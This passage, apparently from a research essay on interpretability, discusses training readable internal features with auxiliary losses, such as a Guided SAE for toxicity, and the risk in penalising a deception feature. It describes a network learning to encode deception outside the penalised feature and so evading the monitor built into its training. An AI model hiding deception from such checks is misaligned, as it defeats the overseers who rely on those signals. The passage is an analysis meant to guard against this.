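The case for such training is that nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to keep a concept in one readable place. An auxiliary loss can do this. The Guided SAE used one with labels to capture toxicity in a single latent, though the language model itself stayed frozen. Some defenders also point to human compassion. People can feel for a friend who is far away, which suggests that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs as well as sights, yet compassion usually survives a lifetime of learning. If this is right, some ways of connecting rewards to internal representations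 must be stable, though nobody has worked out which.

The incentives also differ between the two uses. A loss that trains the feature to rank correctly by politeness doesn't reward the network for encoding politeness outside the feature. The risk is that the feature is redundant and later layers ignore it, which a bottleneck or a test by intervention can reveal. A penalty on deception rewards the network for encoding deception outside the penalized feature if deceptive answers score better on the main task.

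In both uses, the trained measure loses much of its value as evidence because the model was trained to score well on it. Developers need tests that they left out of the loss, such as new probes at other layers, removal of every readable copy, and controlled pairs from a new source. If they repeatedly keep only the models that pass those tests, the tests also become part of the training.
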